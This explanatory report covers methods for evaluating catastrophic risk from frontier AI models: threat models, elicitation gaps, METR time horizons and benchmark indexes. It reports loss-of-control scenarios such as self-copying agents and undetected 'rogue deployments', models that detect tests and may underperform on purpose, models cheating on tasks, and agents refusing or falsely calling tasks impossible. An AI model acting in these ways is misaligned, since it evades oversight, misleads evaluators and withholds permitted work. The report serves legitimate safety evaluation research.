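# Measuring catastrophic risk from AI models: running costs, capability elicitation and transparency

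## What an evaluation of catastrophic risk has to establish

An evaluation of catastrophic risk tests whether an AI model could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as a deliberately started epidemic or the collapse of a country's power supply. Evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and under what safeguards, and outsiders use them to check whether those decisions were sound.

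On its own, a language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of a few letters each. Developers charge by the token, so the number of tokens measures how much computing a model used and, roughly, what it cost. To let a model act, engineers place it in a scaffold (or harness), software that gives it instructions, a memory and tools such as a command line. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A model running in this loop is an agent. One scaffold may bring out far more of a model's ability than another, and agents often do better when they can use more tokens on a task. A test score therefore describes the combination of a model, a scaffold and a token budget.

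### The harms and the evaluators

Evaluators start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a specified catastrophe. Most published work deals with four threat models.

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model gives people without specialist training the help they would need to make one. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out.
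- **Cyberattack.** An agent breaks into computer networks, for an attacker or on its own, with more skill or on a larger scale than defenders can handle.
- **Automated AI research.** AI takes over so much of the work of improving AI that capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, put this ability at the head of its list when it called for new tests of agents in 2025.
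- **Loss of control.** Agents act against the wishes of the people running them, who cannot stop them. An early version of the worry, set out in *ARC Evals new report*, was an agent that acquires money and computers, copies itself and adapts to obstacles. The worry has since moved closer to home: METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most advanced models at four developers, which found it plausible that agents in use inside those companies could have launched a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so.

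Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a system card. Some governments also have institutes that test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart. Both tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

The best-known independent evaluator is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR's earliest listed evaluation, dated March 17, 2023, covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR that December. It accepts free access and tokens from developers but no payment for its evaluations.

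In that first exercise, ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided, and found in preliminary experiments that it was ineffective at this. OpenAI noted an equally important limitation in its report on GPT-4. ARC had early access to several versions of the model but could not fine-tune any of them (train them further on the task), so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a fine-tuned GPT-4 would also have failed.

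### From harm to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure common to developers' safety plans. Evaluators identify the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe or simplified substitutes for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but their description of the procedure doesn't depend on that outlook.

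Reasoning from a catastrophe to a decision takes six inferences. The table illustrates them with a blackout caused by hackers. Barnett and Thiergart name the assumptions about threat coverage, proxy validity, elicitation and warning time. The other two assumptions are implicit in any such argument.

| Inference | In the blackout case | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe to threat model | Attackers enter a power company's office network, reach its control systems and shut them down | The evaluators have covered every route that matters |
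| Threat model to abilities | Finding unknown flaws, moving between machines | Nobody can complete the route without these abilities |
| Abilities to proxy tasks | Break into a simulated company network | A model that fails the proxy would fail the real attack |
| Proxy tasks to score | Success in so many attempts out of so many | The elicitation was adequate: prompts, tools and budget drew out the ability that matters |
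| Score to claim about risk | The model would not materially help attackers | Attackers, defenders and safeguards are as the evaluators suppose |
| Claim to decision | Release the model and train a stronger one | Warning signs will appear early enough to act on |

Small doubts about the six assumptions add up. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. If one failed, the conclusion might still be true, but the test would no longer justify believing it.

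Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle justify the assumptions about threats, proxies and elicitation for misuse, because they need only match what malicious people would think of and manage to do. They see no present way to justify these assumptions for a model acting on its own. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend every assumption, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. They also say that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, so a strict regulator would have to stop frontier development altogether. Their list of assumptions can still be useful to readers who reject that remedy.

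The models of 2026 have put several of the assumptions under strain. Consider coverage of threats. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, contains no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models nevertheless broke into it in every completed run, along paths that the institute had not put there. An evaluator who listed the possible routes beforehand and tested only those would have missed some. (The missing items here are single attack paths. Nothing in the result suggests that a whole category of catastrophe is absent from the usual list.)

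The same experiment gives reason to doubt that evaluations will provide early warning. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt. Complete solutions therefore went from none to all within one developer's line of models, with no intermediate success rate to serve as a warning, though partial progress through the network may have given some sign. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer".

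Failing a proxy task shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the task is *necessary*, meaning that no model could have the ability without being able to do the task. For a pass to be evidence of danger, the task must be close to *sufficient*, so that a model that can do it probably has the dangerous ability too. Few tasks meet both conditions. Open Philanthropy gives the example of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that measures a precursor of catastrophic cyberattack ability but does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown security flaws. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk as well as rule one out.

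*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests measuring how similar tasks are and requiring that proxy results predict results on similar tasks before anyone uses them to draw conclusions about dissimilar ones. Its illustrative standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This is a modest standard, since nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Evaluators often can't check whether a proxy meets even this standard, because they must not perform the dangerous task.

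A proxy can also overstate risk, as the example of automated AI research shows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements of the abilities that bear on AI research. Models kept improving fast on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so an evaluator who tested only coding would overestimate how much of the job a model could take over.

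### Lower limits and upper limits

When an agent completes a task without cheating, it proves that the model has the ability, which sets a lower limit on what the model can do. When the agent fails, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little compute, poor tools or bad instructions. A failure therefore sets an upper limit only if the model had enough resources and the evaluators made enough effort.

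Let *M* be the score that evaluators measured, *C* the score the model could reach with the best elicitation, and *T* the score at which it would become dangerous. Leaving aside luck and cheating, *C* is at least as large as *M*. If *M* reaches *T*, then so does *C*, and the model is at or above the danger level. If *M* falls short of *T*, the model is below the danger level only if the elicitation gap, *C* − *M*, is smaller than the margin, *T* − *M*. Evaluators have to estimate the gap because they don't observe *C*.

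The gap between a model's test score and what it can actually do can be enormous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Another team then put the same model in a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If a developer had set the danger level at 50%, the first result would have seemed to leave a safety margin of 45 percentage points, but the better scaffold and repeated attempts raised the score by 95 points.

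Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations cannot establish any upper limit on a model's capabilities. Their logic is hard to fault, but in practice the size of the margin matters. A model that fails easy tasks even with generous help is unlikely to have an expert's skill. How much evaluators need to elicit also depends on the threat. For misuse, they need only get more out of a model than attackers could, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a version without safety training. For loss of control, the limit that matters is what the model could do when pursuing its own ends, which might include things that no human tester managed to elicit.

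The wide margins are now disappearing. A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model cannot do, and Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite behind METR's time horizon, which measures ability by task length. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in it, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review. A low score from such a model could be deliberate. This is a problem for developers, who justify releases partly by pointing to upper limits on risk, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity.

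### Capability and risk

An upper limit on a model's capability is valuable because if the model cannot do the harmful thing, it doesn't much matter who has access to it or what it is inclined to do. In its summary of an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it tested capability and not alignment (whether a model's aims fit its developers' intentions) because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. But METR could not measure that capability robustly, since the score depended heavily on how it counted the model's frequent cheating. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

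If a model has the ability to cause catastrophic harm, the risk still depends on other conditions. Misuse requires a person who wants to cause the harm, can access the model and can get past its safeguards. Loss of control requires a model disposed to act harmfully, which evaluators call its propensity, and an opportunity to do so without being caught. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models are able to do, and the risk from the versions the public can use may be a good deal lower.

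A model can be very capable while the risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a level of ability meant to trigger further precautions. Risk can also rise without any change to the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out that an existing model might later use newer models as tools, or that society might prove less resilient than expected.

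### A failed hacking test

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, with $50 of tokens for each. All ten fail, and the evaluator reports in a published summary that the model did not complete the attack. This situation is common, though the figures here are invented.

The budget alone could make that summary misleading. If the agent's true chance of success were 5% per attempt, it would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. A criminal who paid $5,000 for a hundred independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

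Now suppose the scaffold was poor and the agent kept losing track of the passwords it had found. Engineers spend a few days giving it a proper memory, which raises its chance of success to 40% per attempt. Three attempts, costing $150, would now succeed at least once 78% of the time. More attempts with the old scaffold might have revealed the 5% success rate, but not that a better scaffold could raise it to 40%.

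The official who decides on the release sees only the summary, which omits the number of attempts, the money spent and the tools the agent had. It also does not show whether the agent got stuck at the first machine, stopped one step short of the last, or refused to take part because of safety training that a determined attacker might remove. If the agent got stuck at the first machine, an ordinary release might be justified. If it stopped one step short, it should be tested again with a larger budget. If it refused, the test did not measure its hacking ability.

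## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Ten failed attacks on a simulated network are hard to compare with a score on programming puzzles because the two tests share no unit. METR provides one by rating each task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can keep running. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, reports that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

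### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR has since changed some details, but the procedure still has five steps.

1. Staff assemble tasks that a computer can score. The first suite had 170 of them: 66 fragments of programming work lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds for a person). One of the longer ones is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours).
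2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale that one very slow person distorts less. Where METR has no reliable times, staff estimate them.
3. The agent attempts each task several times (about eight in 2025, six now). METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards reviewers check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens, since a horizon depends on the budget.
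4. Analysts fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and usually also the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

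Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved 2.3 times, or about 48 minutes. On the same curve, the agent has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

This fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of going irretrievably wrong in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a human. Under this model, every agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, a smaller gap than METR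 measured.

The choice of curve matters more at higher reliability. For the four-hour agent, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes, while the logistic curve implies a little over one minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### The 2025 trend and its revision

In the first results, the horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). They also read through 63 failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failed runs, which were on harder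 tasks than GPT-4's.

The researchers trusted the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for their length, every model's measured horizon will be too low, but the growth rate will hardly change.

That argument depends on the suite staying the same, but METR changed it in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a suite of 228 tasks, made by adding 73 tasks to the earlier suite, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, and the table gives estimates for five of them, in minutes.

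| Model | Horizon, old suite | Horizon, new suite | 95% interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The new figures mostly lie inside the old error bars. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, quotes a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The new figure is 5 hours and 20 minutes, and the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

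The trend changed more than one would expect from the changes to individual estimates, because the estimates fell for the oldest models in the comparison and rose for the newest. Under the old estimates, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, or grown about tenfold a year. Under the new ones, it had doubled every 89 days, or grown about seventeenfold a year. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had not rerun the earliest models and used their old values.

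METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would slightly change what it is measuring. It considers the new suite better. But changing the tasks (and, slightly, the selection of models) produced an apparent acceleration of this size, which is a good reason not to read much into the next small change in the trend.

When METR changed its task suite, it also switched from its own software to Inspect, AISI's open-source system. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse under Inspect. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But most of the revision came from the change in tasks and from chance.

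### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, evaluators need tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In a logistic fit, a task that the agent passes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it passes half the time. A suite can therefore have hundreds of tasks and still give a poor estimate for a strong model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

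The effect was obvious by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR didn't take the number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses (METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more). But she took the result as evidence that she had been too cautious. In January she had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and within weeks a model had reached about half that.

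METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are at least 16 hours long. When METR added the model to its page in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A fair number of tasks lasting several hours support the lower end of the interval, but very few support the upper end, which is the end that matters for ruling out a dangerous ability.

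The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks, but they are slow to make. A professional needs a working week for one attempt at a 40-hour task, and the attempt may fail. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on their two suites of longer tasks, and only 286 succeeded.

### The November 2026 update

METR released its replacement on November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated models' time horizons on tasks much longer than the old ones, published diagnostics of the time horizon, and added a separate measure called MCI, which has its own statistical model. They also included open-ended tasks that depend on judgement.

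The trend continued on long tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is about 40 hours, Astra reached the level that Cotra said in January had a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year.

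It is less clear that progress sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days that METR had calculated in January for the period since 2024 and almost the same as the older figure of 109. The tasks and probably the range of dates differ, so the comparison is rough. (Press reports gave the original chart's doubling time as about four months. That is close to the January figure for models since 2023, which was 131 days. The 2025 paper's own figure was seven months.)

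The results on judgement were much weaker. The models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. This is probably because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

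So a one-week horizon applies to work whose result can be checked. Two judgement tasks are far too few to estimate how much the horizon would differ for the rest of a researcher's job.

### Pooling many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI measures capability without timing humans. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, standardised tests that developers and others already run, into one scale of general capability. The best models soon score close to full marks on any single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented the combined scale as a way to follow trends for longer than one benchmark allows.

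The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, along with a slope *α* that sets how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), which has the same S-shape as METR's curve. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

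The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be expected to score 12% and GPT-5 88%, and a new model that scored 73% would be placed at 145. If the new model were then tested on a harder benchmark that had not been used on the other two, its score would help to place that benchmark on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses chains of such overlaps to compare models across years, and proposes monitoring the resulting trend for sudden accelerations.

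The slope of the best ECI score over time roughly doubled in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, and finds that only OpenAI's slope changed that year. Anthropic's slope changed in a similar way in late 2025. Some people attribute this later change to AI's help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. ECI scores show when models improved but not why, so they can't be used to decide between these explanations.

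Pooling also hides differences between abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to placing people and AI models on a single scale, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, and uses four scales instead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, which would leave the slope of an ECI chart without a clear meaning. That conclusion seems too strong for an evaluator's purposes, because an ECI score does predict results on particular benchmarks. Still, a gain of ten points needn't mean the same gain in danger everywhere on the scale.

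In late 2026 a third kind of evidence conflicted with the indexes. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. ECI and METR's MCI show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposes that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might predict each token much better and yet gain less from working at length. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its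 research reports. Until someone tests it, whether an evaluator sees steady progress or a sharp acceleration will depend on which measure they use.

### Objections and METR's answers

People well outside the field follow METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It also notes that people post the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the workforce. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

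To find out how much this tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar pace on both, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. METR later found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons were quite different in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

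Data from inside AI companies pose a harder challenge to benchmark-based time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He finds the benchmark-based horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. The benchmark-based horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

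Another part of the gap may come from whose time is counted. When METR tested agents on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR would rate at four hours might thus take an experienced insider between 13 and 48 minutes. If OpenAI's internal figures reflect the time of people who know the code, this difference alone could explain a large part of a 33-fold gap, but not why the gap is growing. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the assumption that messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point will be hard to defend.

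Human time may also be a poor guide to what is difficult for a machine. Models fail at some spatial reasoning problems that people solve in seconds, and quickly finish some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time. On METR's first suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over models. But the relation is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

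Frontier models passed through that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates how much their ability grew in those years. Beyond 30 minutes the relation is close to linear again, which is reassuring about the recent trend, though data are sparse for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as suites add longer tasks.

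The human times also contain errors. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked them in several ways. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of a task that half the professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. This is expected from the formula, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same.

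ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, though METR has the data to check. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart's slope shows.

### What a horizon implies about catastrophe

Time horizons are most relevant to automated AI research and loss of control, where the worry is an agent that can complete long projects unaided. They are somewhat useful for assessing the risk of cyberattack, because the suite includes security tasks, but almost no use for biological weapons. The horizon is an average over many tasks, so a model with a horizon of a few hours may be able to do a particular job that takes experts weeks, and that job alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

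It is also tempting to treat 50% as the chance that any given attempt succeeds. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours at the time, shows why this is wrong. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks. In fact about a third of them stayed unsolved. An attacker therefore gains less from repetition than the horizon suggests when the job is one that the model cannot do, and needs no repetition when it is one that the model always does. (Six failures, like the ten failed attacks in the earlier example, don't prove inability.)

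Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work (167 hours) as a level worth forecasting, though there is no particular number of hours above which AI becomes dangerous. They could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even with 50% reliability, would be transformative and perhaps capable of catastrophic harm. Their central forecast was that AI would reach this level in mid-2029.

On the newer figures, a 167-hour horizon is much closer. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months each. If the starting estimate is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the time remaining could be anywhere from three months to twelve. A developer that needs six months to prepare safeguards could not tell from this whether it has enough time.

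## Drawing out a model's full capability

Better prompts, tools or scaffolds can raise a model's score, so evaluators try to improve on the first result before relying on it. METR (2024) set out a procedure for this in its guidelines on capability elicitation. METR called its recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, but its method of sorting failures helps interpret much of the later evidence.

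### METR's procedure

Evaluators aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without first doing all of that work. They split their tasks into a development set, which they may study and tune the agent on, and a held-out test set. Tuning on the test tasks would fit the agent to them, making the score a poor measure of how it performs on other tasks.

To tune an agent, evaluators first make sure the model has had enough training to follow instructions and use tools. They also give it a scaffold that lets it reason before acting, run commands and keep track of a task too long for it to process at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. They then run the agent on the development set, read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.

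METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and one small fix would remove it on nearly every task. For example, the agent refuses on ethical grounds, waits for approval from a user who doesn't exist, or submits unchecked work with most of its tokens unused. Bugs count too, such as a scaffold that cuts off the end of the instructions. A *real* failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or can't use something it learned earlier in the task. Other failures involve *tradeoffs*, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry may make careless mistakes on other tasks.

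An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can usually spot a spurious failure and correct it. Spurious failures also tend to go in one direction. If an agent always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could correct this, but an agent that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates is probably bad at judging difficulty.

Evaluators fix all the spurious failures on the development set and make a serious effort to fix the rest. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.

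On the test set, evaluators correct only the spurious failures and any tradeoffs they decided beforehand to treat the same way. To correct a failure, they may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run where it went wrong and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

METR lists several signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. Success should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluators tuned too closely to the development tasks. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. If decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat lower the total score, the evaluators may be gaming the evaluation.

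Finally, the evaluators explain each remaining failure in writing. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover later improvements. In a companion report, METR (2024) explained that those improvements might come from the developer before its next round of tests, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy).

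METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It acknowledged that the work is laborious, and that evaluators can underestimate a model by mistaking a fixable failure for a real limitation, or overestimate it by dismissing a real limitation as fixable.

### Spurious failures and how to count them

Agents often fail tasks for reasons other than a lack of capability. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the scaffold's instructions required one every turn. Several gave up readily on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in effect that the task was impossible with the information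 provided.

Giving up is the hardest of these failures to classify, because an agent that declares a task impossible may really have run out of ideas. METR counts it as spurious if the agent abandons the whole task with plenty of tokens left, but as a tradeoff if the agent only drops one approach too soon.

New models can also have trouble with the test software. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 and found that it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They had to work on those problems before they could learn much about its abilities.

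Sometimes a flawed test makes a model look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluators. A scoring bug in METR's task suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict marking in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks.

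Kirgis and colleagues also examined a test in which agents serve airline customers, and concluded that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks caused it to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50%. Their measure counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, which magnifies the effect of any fault. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, an otherwise perfect agent would fail 41% of the tasks.

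No team can closely read thousands of transcripts when many are as long as a novel. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a joint paper by British, American and other evaluators on how to build and validate software that scans transcripts.

Once reviewers have found the spurious failures, how they count them can determine the result. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 50 tasks, and 12 of its 30 failures are spurious.

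| Treatment of the 12 | Calculation | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% | The agent would have failed them all anyway |
| Drop them | 20 ÷ 38 | 53% | They would have gone like the other 38 |
| Count them as successes | 32 ÷ 50 | 64% | The agent would have solved them all |

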